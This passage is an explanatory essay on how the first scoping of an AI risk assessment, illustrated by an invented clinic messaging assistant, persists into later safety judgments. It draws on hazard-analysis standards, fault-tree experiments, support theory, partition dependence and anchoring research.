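# How the First Scoping of an AI System Shapes Later Safety Judgments

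## What scoping decides and how its influence can be measured

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to determine what harm a system could cause, how likely and severe it would be, and whether the people responsible should accept it. Hospitals, engineering firms, regulators and AI developers all carry out such assessments. Each begins with a scope, which is an initial statement of the system, uses, affected people and kinds of failure that the assessors will consider.

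Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this planning stage a key step because it determines which impacts assessors emphasize, whom they consult, which tools they use and how much risk they will accept. This point is about procedure and leaves open how far a poor first scope distorts the final judgment and how readily assessors correct it. Lock-in occurs when a first scope persists in later conclusions even though information that should change it exists or could be obtained.

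### From boundary to verdict

In an invented example, a clinic wants an AI assistant to reply to routine messages that patients send through its online portal and forward the rest to a nurse. The project team writes a four-word first scope: "patients, wrong medical advice".

The team starts with the system boundary. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, describes a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so the analyst has to choose where it ends. The handbook advises including the parts over which the designers have some control. For example, a nuclear engineer can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. The clinic's team includes only the language model and its replies, and leaves out the nurse's queue of forwarded messages, although the clinic controls that too.

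The team next defines the intended use. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, pairs intended use with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Having drawn the boundary around replies, the team describes the use as answering routine medical questions. This description leaves out a lonely patient who writes every night, although such use is easy to foresee.

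The team derives the stakeholders from the use. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. This includes people who never chose to deal with the system. The clinic's team writes "patients" because it thinks of whoever asks the medical questions. Handbooks differ on the order of these steps. ISO/IEC put users and other affected people before intended use, and Leveson and Thomas begin with stakeholders and draw the boundary later. In either order, the first step narrows the next. The EU's AI Act writes this kind of dependence into law. *Article 27*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, requires certain organisations that deploy high-risk AI to list the categories of people it is likely to affect, and then the specific risks of harm to those categories. This wording creates no duty to look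 for harms to a group missing from the list.

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas require assessors to trace every hazard to a loss, defined as the loss of something a stakeholder values. With patients as the only stakeholders and injury as the only loss, the clinic's team identifies only one hazard: the assistant sends incorrect medical advice.

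The team then looks for failure modes, the ways the system or one of its parts can go wrong. For example, the assistant might confuse two drugs or follow an outdated guideline. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts a standard engineering definition of failure, in which the system stops performing a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. The intended use determines which functions are required, so a search for failures can miss harm done by a system that works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft that flies into the ground under full control. Similarly, a patient who needed an examination could stay at home even if every reply from the clinic's assistant was correct.

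Assessors base their tests on the hazard list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for AI risk, now under revision, in which the "map" function covers scoping and listing risks. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), assessors choose metrics for the risks they listed while mapping, starting with the most significant. Eight of the thirteen items on evaluating a system contain the phrase "as identified in the map function", including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness. The clinic's team therefore collects 500 medical questions and has doctors grade the replies for accuracy.

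The team then rates the risk. ISO/IEC define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where the probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Each of these can differ between groups. A fluent reader may notice an odd dose and call the clinic, while someone who struggles with the language may take the tablets. The team estimates the chance of avoiding harm for the fluent reader and applies it to everybody. It rates the harm as "unlikely" and its severity as "moderate", which the simple matrix in Queensland Treasury's *A Guide to Risk Management* (2020) converts to a "low" risk.

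The team concludes that the assistant is safe. ISO/IEC warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. In that narrower sense, the team may well be right as far as wrong advice to patients is concerned. A scope can also affect a decision before anyone runs a test, since NIST expects organisations to know enough after mapping to make an initial go/no-go decision.

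### What a second scope would add

A second team looks at the same assistant but begins by asking whose life the messages touch. Its list is longer:

- Relatives, who write on behalf of a parent or a child and may receive private information or act on advice meant for someone else.
- Staff. The nurse now gets only the hard messages, and may have to answer for replies she never saw.
- People writing in a second language. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the style of a message changed and its clinical content stayed the same. Style and fluency are different things, but the result is reason enough to test for this.
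- Emotional dependence, as with the patient who writes every night.
- Delayed care. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), reviewers found that some AI replies to cancer patients offered acknowledgment and reassurance without clear guidance. A reply like that may contain no wrong advice at all, so a doctor grading for accuracy would have little to mark down.

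It is harder to say how much a first list misses in practice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case close to the clinic's problem. Physicians and researchers first brainstormed 37 codes for errors that AI-drafted replies to patients might contain. A language model then went through 1,000 real exchanges from Stanford Health Care, using the list and proposing a new code whenever none fitted. After a physician had reviewed the result and coded a further 100 examples by hand, the list had 59 codes.

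Some of the growth came from splitting codes that were too broad, so it doesn't show that the first list missed 22 hazards. The number of top-level domains fell from six to five. The most obvious category, "wrong medical advice", also looks like a decent first guess about single drafts. When a physician checked 100 drafts, 57 contained an error, and the domain-level counts were 54 for clinical reasoning, 16 for communication, two for bias and none for privacy. These are not base rates, because the researchers had chosen half the drafts for already having an automated error flag. The researchers also kept only exchanges that formed one discrete turn, so their scope ruled out finding dependence, which builds up over many turns.

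### Three ways a first scope can persist

Some of the first scoping's influence persists as a matter of logic, because a hazard that nobody listed gets no test and no rating. Queensland Treasury says that a risk the assessors fail to identify "will not be included in further analysis". This can happen even when the assessors reason well. Careful doctors who grade 500 replies for accuracy will produce a good estimate of accuracy, but their grades won't measure other hazards. NIST asks assessors to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, which helps with hazards that someone considered and set aside but does little for hazards that nobody thought of.

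An initial scope can also persist for psychological reasons, because people's judgments are drawn towards listed items and early numbers even when they are free to go beyond them. In a classic experiment, people shown a fault tree for a car that will not start largely failed to notice that whole branches of causes were missing. Ziosi and colleagues report a similar worry that published catalogues of AI risks can convey a misleading sense of completeness. Leveson and Thomas advise assessors to start with about seven to ten system-level hazards, partly because gaps are harder to spot in a long and detailed list. This is practitioners' advice, and they cite no experiment for it.

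Early scoping decisions persist in organisations through documents, budgets and routines. In Queensland Treasury's more detailed matrix, a low rating means "accept the risk" under routine management, a high rating brings a quarterly review by senior managers, and an extreme rating brings a monthly review. The rating therefore also determines who will review a hazard, and a hazard wrongly rated low gets the least attention from the people with the power to reclassify it. Article 27 also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This saves work, but it can carry over omissions from the earlier assessment, even between organisations.

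The three kinds of persistence call for different repairs. If the clinic's team adds "delayed care" to its form, logical persistence ends because somebody now has to fill in that box. They may still enter a number close to the one they gave for wrong advice. Even if the whole team comes to see delayed care as the bigger danger, it may have already spent the testing budget on doctors grading for accuracy.

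### What each kind of evidence can show

Random assignment is the most direct way to measure the effect of a scope. An experimenter gives every assessor the same file on the clinic's assistant. Chance decides who also receives the narrow scope and who receives the broad one. All of them then answer an identical question, for instance how likely the assistant is to harm anyone within a year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because only chance separates the groups, the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the scope:

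D₁ = (mean rating, broad scope) − (mean rating, narrow scope)

To measure lock-in, the experimenter then shows both groups the same new information, perhaps a file of complaints from relatives, and asks again. If D₂ is the remaining difference between the groups' averages, D₂/D₁ is the share of the first effect that remains. For example, if the averages were 50 and 30 at first and 54 and 48 afterwards, the difference shrank from 20 points to 6, so 30% of it remained. Both groups must answer the same question, because if the narrow group were asked only about wrong advice, the difference would reflect the questions rather than anyone's judgment.

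Such experiments tend to be short, their participants have little at stake, and a procurement contract or three years of budgets is hard to randomise. They are therefore much better for measuring psychological persistence than organisational persistence.

Comparing hazard lists with later accidents gets closer to real practice. The researcher takes an old assessment, collects the accidents that followed and counts what share of them involved a listed hazard. A low share is worrying, but it does not measure the effect of the scope, since a different scope might have missed the same accidents. The count can also be biased in either direction. If a listed hazard led to good precautions, there may be no accident to count, which makes the list look worse than it was. Unreported harms are also missing from the count, and these may be the ones the assessors overlooked, which would make the list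 look better than it was. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that hardly anyone is likely to go through a patient's chatbot history after a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that drew public attention over those that were most probable or most severe.

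Investigations of single cases offer the most detail. Investigators can read the minutes, interview the engineers and trace one omission from the first planning document to the harm, as they did after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A good investigation can establish that scoping led to harm and how, but not how strong the effect is. Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, and they already know what it was. They don't examine the many assessments that may have had equally narrow scopes but no accident.

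Of these three methods, only random assignment directly measures how strong an effect is. The other two are still needed because an effect found in a one-hour experiment may be negligible or far larger inside an organisation.

### Why assessors narrow at all

A narrow scope can still be the right choice. Khlaaf argues that the risks of general-purpose models have been intractable to evaluate because, without a defined operating envelope, the models have too many possible applications and therefore too many risks. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, which describes the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, and an assessor who names the conditions can at least test for them. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft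 design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

An operating envelope of this kind is useful when it limits where the system runs, but a written scope doesn't necessarily limit anything. Suppose the clinic sets the scope as "fluent adult patients." If it sends all other messages straight to a nurse, its assessment covers the people whom the assistant answers. If the assistant still answers everyone, other people are exposed to the system but left out of the assessment.

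The important questions about a given narrowing are how much error it adds and how easily someone can correct it. If the clinic left out relatives, it might need only an afternoon of interviews to correct the omission. If it left out delayed care, it could need a year of follow-up data that nobody arranged to collect. In principle, correction is always possible. NIST tells organisations to keep mapping as the context changes, and Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to reveal new hazards and send the analyst back to the list. Ziosi and colleagues see a tension in existing frameworks, which treat scoping as an early planning task but also recommend continuous revision. They think this tension is greater for AI systems that keep changing after release. Somebody also has to decide that a revision is due. Under Article 27, the deployer must update the assessment when it considers that some element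 has changed or gone out of date, and the deployer is usually the organisation that wrote the scope.

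## Causes left off the list

Before anyone can revise a scope, someone has to notice what is missing from it. Psychologists have used fault trees to test how well people notice such omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes. Engineers use them to assess reactors and other complex systems. Since no tree can name every cause, its author may add a residual category, such as "all other problems", for the rest.

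When a list omits a cause, people in experiments assign most of that cause's probability to the listed causes rather than to the residual category. A residual category therefore protects against a narrow scope less than it seems to.

### The car that would not start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they first published in 1978 as *Fault Trees*. College students imagined drivers whose engines fail to start, delaying their trips by at least a minute. The students looked at a tree of possible causes and estimated how many of every 100 such delays each one caused. Their estimates had to add up to 100.

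One group saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the six named branches. Pruned tree 1 lacked the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and pruned tree 2 lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Everyone read that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

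The experimenters reasoned that removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make cars any less likely to fail in that way. Students with the full tree gave the starting system, ignition and mischief 39.0% of failures between them, and gave the residual category 7.8%. Students with pruned tree 1 should therefore have given the residual about 46.8%. The experimenters later repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The average answers, in per cent, were:

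| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree 1 | Students, pruned tree 2 | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of people* | *93* | *29* | *26* | *13* | *16* |
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
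| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *Residual needed* | – | *46.8* | *61.1* | – | *44.1* |

On pruned tree 1, the probability students assigned to unlisted causes should have grown sixfold, but it only doubled. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although the students had no new information about batteries.

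The share of the omitted probability that reached the residual category is a useful summary. Slovic and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from their averages:

share = (observed residual − full-tree residual) / (needed residual − full-tree residual)

This is (14.0 − 7.8) / (46.8 − 7.8), or about 16%, for students with pruned tree 1, about 28% for students with pruned tree 2, and about 41% for the mechanics.

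Even 16% may be too high. If the students had not thought of the missing branches at all, their answers should match the full-tree answers with those three branches deleted and the rest scaled up to total 100%. That calculation gives the battery 43.2%, fuel 31.6%, other engine problems 12.4% and the residual 12.8%. The students' actual answers were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%, so on this tree they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. Students with pruned tree 2 did a little better, with a residual of 22.7% compared with the 16.7% that complete forgetting would give.

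The "needed" figures come from other people's guesses, not from the true causes of starting failures, and the students and the mechanics disagreed a good deal about the battery and the ignition. So although the experiment shows that judgments depend on the list, it doesn't show which list makes them more accurate.

The students in this first study divided a fixed total of 100 failures among causes, so a short list could change only each cause's share. A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If this carries over to the clinic's messaging assistant, leaving delayed care off the list could lower the team's estimate of the assistant's total risk, even if the form has a box for other harms.

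### How much experience helps

Slovic and colleagues' description of the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" to the deletions as lay people seems too harsh given their own data. On the same pruned tree, 41% of the omitted probability reached the mechanics' residual category, against 16% for the students, though more than half still did not. If the mechanics had completely forgotten the omitted causes, their residual would have been 9.7%, but it was 21.5%. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so a few unusual answers could have moved these averages a lot.

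Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject of a pruned tree were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, offers a plausible reason why knowledge helps only partly. Experienced engineers are good at finding errors because they recognise cues that point to a flaw. A wrong connection in a diagram is such a cue, but a missing branch may provide none. Engineers probably judge a tree to be complete based on how complete and incomplete trees for similar problems looked in the past.

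Strigini adds that this kind of expertise requires experience with many past problems and a way to learn the right answers. Mechanics often see cars that won't start, and they usually discover why. The first people to assess an AI assistant for a clinic lack both the experience and the feedback, however good they are at medicine or software. The mechanics' 41% may therefore be closer to a best case than a typical one.

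### Why the missing causes stay missing

The students' answers might have been more reasonable than they look. A student could have assumed that whoever drew the tree would include the important causes, and sensibly inferred a small residual. Another might have thought of a missing cause and filed it under a different heading. For example, someone who remembers that a loose wire can prevent a spark, but sees no ignition branch, might count the wire under the battery. Students may also have relied on availability, judging how common other problems are by how easily examples come to mind, and the phrase "all other problems" brings up very few.

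Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted causes into categories. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the underestimate. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever a tree's designers could not define its causes or categories clearly.

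The difference matters for a safety assessment because a misfiled hazard, unlike a forgotten one, is still counted, but its heading may lead the team to run the wrong test. If the clinic's team files "a reassuring reply kept the patient at home" under "wrong medical advice", it may correctly raise the rating for wrong advice but will still test only for accuracy.

When people judge by availability, they may rely on the causes they recall or on how easy it feels to recall them. In one of Ofir's experiments, people who had to give fewer reasons for a failure assigned the residual category a higher share than people who had to give more. Producing many reasons felt difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Two further experiments indicated that people with little knowledge of the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while people with more knowledge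 relied on what they recalled.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put findings like these into a general theory of judged probability. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. If A is the description in question and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

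P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The support for a general description is usually smaller than the combined support for its parts, because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities and makes each one more salient.

Suppose a member of the clinic's team is thinking about the assistant's next harmful incident. For this person, "wrong medical advice" has a support of 6 and "some other problem" has a support of 2, so the judged probability of some other problem is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. A colleague then replaces "some other problem" with "delayed care, a privacy breach, emotional dependence or something else", which have supports of 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their total is 5, so the judged probability rises to 5 / (5 + 6), or about 45%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

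The theory also predicts that judgments of two complementary events add up to 100%, while separate judgments of three or more causes add up to more. This second property is called subadditivity, because the probability of the whole is less than the sum of the probabilities of its parts. If three causes each have a support of 3, but "one of the other two" has a support of only 4 when they aren't named, each cause is given a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%, and the three judgments add up to 129%. A risk register in which different specialists each rate their own hazard could contain this error unnoticed, because nobody has to make the ratings add up to 100%.

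Tversky and Koehler report that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Participants in the car experiment judged frequencies, estimating the number of delays out of 100. Unpacking may therefore matter more on forms that require the probability of a single event, although the car experiment did not compare the two.

### The pull of an equal split

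The number of entries on a list can affect judgments even when nobody has forgotten anything. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little for what he or she knows. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a similar idea as a weighted mix. In simplified form, the judged probability of an event E on a list of n entries is

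J(E) = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × b(E)

where b(E) is what the assessor would say without any influence from the list, and λ is the weight of the equal split, between 0 and 1.

Suppose an assessor believes that 60% of harmful incidents will come from wrong medical advice, and λ is 0.5, so that this belief and an even split across the form's entries get equal weight. If the form has only two entries, "wrong medical advice" and "all other problems", the answer is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 60%, or 55%. If the form has five entries, the answer is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60%, or 40%. The assessor's belief is the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the number of entries on the form.

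In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible too. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted cannot fully account for it.

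*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) lends support to this argument by comparing two ways of asking the same question about the weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a starting point of 1/2. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. People gave higher probabilities for the first version. They already know that a week has seven days, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the difference.

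The equal split can't explain the whole car result either. On the full tree, it alone gives each of the seven entries λ/7. The students gave mischief only 5.1%, so λ can't have been much above 0.36. Pruning tree 1 merges four entries into one, which replaces four contributions of λ/7 with one of λ/4. With λ at its maximum, this lowers the expected residual from 46.8% to about 35%, but the students gave it 14%. If λ was the same for both trees, the equal split accounts for at most about a third of the shortfall. The obvious candidate for explaining the rest is that the missing causes didn't come to mind.

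### What recent replications found

Many of these experiments are decades old and used small groups, so modern replications would be valuable, but there seem to be few. Researchers reproduced the underestimate of the residual category several times up to 2000, but there seems to be no large preregistered repeat of the car experiment.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) is a better test of partition dependence. It repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans recruited online. For the question about Sunday, the average answer was 31.9% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 26.7% when it suggested seven. In another weather question, an equal split over the seven days gave 5/7 rather than 1/2, so the theory predicted a higher average for the seven-possibility wording. The average was 66.9% with that wording and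 56.8% with the two-possibility wording.

The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. Their average estimate was 59.9% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no outcome and 47.5% when it suggested a choice among ten candidates. The wording made no clear difference when the question was which company's shares would rise most.

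Most of the effects were smaller in the replication than in the original studies. For the Sunday question, the standardised difference between the groups was 0.25, compared with about 0.55 across all three questions of that type in the original data. For safety decisions, it matters more that one result disappeared. In the original research, 23% of people chose a risky bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested many. In the replication, the shares were 21% and 24%, which is not a reliable difference and, if anything, is in the opposite direction.

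Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, although they settled part of the rule for counting successes only after seeing the data. Their results support a modest effect on the numbers people write down, but give no reason to think that this effect alone changes what people choose. However, if an organisation uses a fixed matrix to convert ratings into decisions, a shift of a few points may move a hazard across the line between "low" and "medium" and change the decision without anyone making a separate choice.

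Each group in the car experiment saw only one tree, so the results show how large a list's initial effect can be, but they don't measure lock-in, or how long that effect lasts.

### Extending the list

The obvious remedy is to have assessors look for missing causes before they estimate anything. Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested this in 1988 by having managers extend a fault tree, and the managers then underestimated the residual category less. This fits the availability explanation, since a cause that someone has just written down is easier to bring to mind.

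Ofir's results suggest taking care over how to ask for more hazards. If a facilitator demands twenty more from people who know little about the system, the last ten may be so hard to find that people conclude there can't be many left. Asking for three or four may work better. Giving each new hazard its own line on the form should also help, because a hazard left under "other" still depends on somebody remembering it when writing down a number.

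A new line on the form doesn't need much detail. Slovic and colleagues report that people gave similar answers whether a tree's branches were described briefly or at length. Mentioning a branch was enough for people to estimate how troublesome it would look when fully detailed. Most of the benefit for the clinic's team may therefore come from writing "delayed care" on the form, before anyone works out all the ways care could be delayed.

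A longer list can also distort judgments. When the experimenters presented a given set of car problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to those problems. Suppose the clinic's form has four entries and an assessor believes that wrong medical advice accounts for 40% of the risk. With λ at 0.5, the assessor writes 32.5%, which understates that belief. If a colleague then splits the entry into "wrong drug", "wrong dose" and "outdated guideline", making six entries, the assessor's figures for the three parts add up to 45%, which overstates it.

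This distortion is easy to introduce by accident. Specialists can usually name many forms of the problem they know best, so a team of doctors might write ten lines about clinical accuracy and one about relatives. The list would look thorough, but the relatives would get a smaller share than they had on a list of three.

Long lists of causes may also raise people's estimates of the total risk. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste by going through every unlikely way radioactivity might escape. The audience may come away surprised at how many things could go wrong. Slovic and colleagues cite the early debate over recombinant DNA as a real example, in which scientists raised remote hazards as a precaution and soon regretted the alarm that followed. Neither example shows that the higher estimates were wrong, since a person who had never thought about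 buried waste might well have started too low.

It therefore matters whether a new entry adds a harm the list did not cover or only divides one it did. "Delayed care" adds something to "wrong medical advice", while "wrong dose" mostly does not. When the distinction is unclear, a team can have its members rate the same risks on two lists that divide them differently. In the clinic example, wrong advice got 32.5% as one entry out of four and 45% as three entries out of six. An equal split would give it 25% on the first list and 50% on the second. Weighted by λ, that 25-point difference accounts for the 12.5-point gap in the ratings, so λ is 0.5 and the underlying belief is 40%.

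Real answers will be less tidy, and the calculation only works if the assessor holds the same belief both times. If the second list includes a cause the assessor had forgotten, their belief should change, and averaging the two answers would bring back part of the original mistake.

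## First numbers and first wordings

After a team lists its hazards, it has to estimate how likely each one is. Later estimates tend to move towards the first number anyone mentions, an effect called anchoring. The wording of the question can also change the answers, even when nobody has mentioned a number.

In a standard anchoring experiment, participants judge whether an unknown quantity is higher or lower than some number, called the anchor, and then estimate the quantity themselves. In the best-known version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, participants spun a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of UN members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair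 and Jørgensen, 2018) gives the median estimates as 25% for participants who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

The anchoring index expresses this pull as a fraction:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Calculated with medians instead of means, the index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

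Suppose researchers ask half of a group of assessors whether the clinic's assistant has more or less than a 5% chance of harming someone within a year, and ask the other half the same question with 45%. If the two halves give average estimates of 14% and 30%, the index is 16 / 40, or 0.4. If the same index holds for other anchors, a colleague who opens a meeting with "10%" instead of "30%" will lower everyone else's estimate by about 8 points.

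Points are the right unit for a team that has to place a risk in a matrix, but researchers can't average them with results measured in years of prison or lines of code. So they divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of answers within a group. If the standard deviation in the clinic example is 20 points, the 16-point difference becomes a standardised effect of 16 / 20, or 0.8.

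### Why a number pulls

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes several rival explanations of anchoring. According to the insufficient adjustment account, people start from the anchor, know it may be wrong and move away from it, but stop too soon. An assessor who hears "5%" and finds it too low might go up to 14%, but would have said 22% without hearing any number.

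According to the selective accessibility account, people first consider whether the anchor could be correct, which brings to mind evidence in its favour. That evidence is still fresh when they make their own estimate. The assessor who hears "5%" thinks of accurate replies, while the one who hears "45%" thinks of replies that went wrong.

In the scale distortion account, the anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean, but not what people believe. After someone has said "45%", 14% sounds tiny. An assessor who thinks harm is fairly unlikely may then write 30% to express an opinion they would otherwise have written as 14%.

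These accounts have different consequences for a safety review. If selective accessibility is right, an early number could influence which tests the team runs, because it changes the evidence people think of. If scale distortion is right, an early number may distort only the numbers people give later, and the team could avoid some of that distortion by asking what people would do about the risk. Some of the legal experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues review fit scale distortion well. In these experiments, mock jurors awarded more money when the plaintiff demanded more, but they didn't think the plaintiff had suffered worse harm.

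Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not favour either selective accessibility or scale distortion, and they describe insufficient adjustment as an older model with limited popularity. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, gives new support to insufficient adjustment. Its results best fit that model and accounts based on noise in people's judgments, and fit selective accessibility less well.

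### How strong the pull is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, is the largest summary of the evidence. The average standardised effect (Hedges' g) across its 2,601 effect sizes is 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If answers follow a bell curve, then at this effect size a random person who saw a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a random person who saw a low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring.

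This average is a poor guide to any particular setting, because about 94% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The pull was weak or absent when people merely happened to see a number, when the number measured something else (such as a price before a probability), and when it was random. The wheel of fortune demonstration, though memorable, is therefore not typical.

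Published effects may also be too large. The meta-analysis still finds a large effect after extensive corrections for publication bias, but Bystranowski and colleagues see possible signs of such bias in the legal studies. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in the title of their replication and re-evaluation, *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and each experiment has two groups of 20 people. The standard error is then about 0.32, so a result has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, every published effect in the expected direction will be at least twice the true one.

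The legal meta-analysis covers decisions closer to a safety review, in which people turn a complicated file into a single number. Across 29 studies with 8,549 participants, the effect was 0.91 when researchers compared high and low anchors, and 0.58 when they compared an anchor with no anchor. The smaller figure is more useful for a team that wants to know what it would have said without an anchor.

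In one series of experiments, professional judges' sentences shifted towards the prison term that a prosecutor had demanded, and even towards one suggested by a computer science student. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance affect how strongly the anchor influences judgments.

### When the number comes from a colleague

In a safety review, the first number usually comes from a colleague and concerns the risk the team is assessing. The other reviewers often have to confirm or change it, as participants in the standard experiment have to compare their answer with the anchor.

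Several findings suggest that these conditions favour strong anchoring. In the preregistered metastudy, less informative anchors had smaller effects, so a colleague's considered figure should have more influence than an arbitrary one. Mental load increased anchoring, which is a concern for reviews rushed before a launch. People who felt they knew more about a subject were less anchored, but the first assessors of a new AI system may not know much about how it fails. Financial incentives made little or no difference in the metastudy, although they were associated with weaker anchoring in the larger meta-analysis. The metastudy is better evidence here because it varied the conditions experimentally, while the meta-analysis compared studies that differed in many other ways.

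A number can influence an estimate even when its source has little authority. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment in which software professionals estimated how long a project would take after learning what the customer expected. They knew the customer wasn't competent to make such estimates, but the customer's figure still affected theirs strongly. When asked afterwards, they said it had affected them only a little or not at all.

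Moving towards a colleague's number can also be reasonable. Suppose two equally competent assessors have looked at different evidence. One says 10%, and the other privately thinks 30%. If the second moves to 20%, both estimates get equal weight, which is a sensible way to combine what the assessors know. An experimenter who measured only the movement would record an anchoring index of 0.5. The movement is an error when the colleague's figure was a guess, or when it came from the same evidence and the team counts that evidence twice. The measured effects therefore can't be treated as amounts of error when the anchor is relevant.

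Most of these experiments measure only how far an anchor moves an estimate. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect survives better information. They had 108 computer science researchers each review a fake paper. Some saw an animated chart with the paper's main result. Others saw a single frozen frame, which made the result look much weaker. After this second group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

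Liu and colleagues measured the difference between the groups as the chance that a random score from the full-animation group was higher than a random score from the frozen-frame group, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.50 means no difference. For scores on the paper's evaluation, the category the chart affected most directly, the value was 0.64 before the correction and 0.49 after. For the overall score, it fell from 0.59 to 0.50. By D₂/D₁, the measure of lock-in introduced earlier, essentially none of the first impression remained.

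This is encouraging, but a sample of 108 could miss a modest amount of anchoring. The correction was also unusually easy to accept, since it was clear, came at once and didn't suggest that the reviewers had made a mistake. A file of complaints about the clinic's assistant would be harder to interpret, and some of the people reading it would be the ones who had approved the assistant.

### Same facts or different facts

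Framing effects are changes in judgment caused by how someone presents a problem. Equivalence framing rewords the same facts, while emphasis framing highlights different ones.

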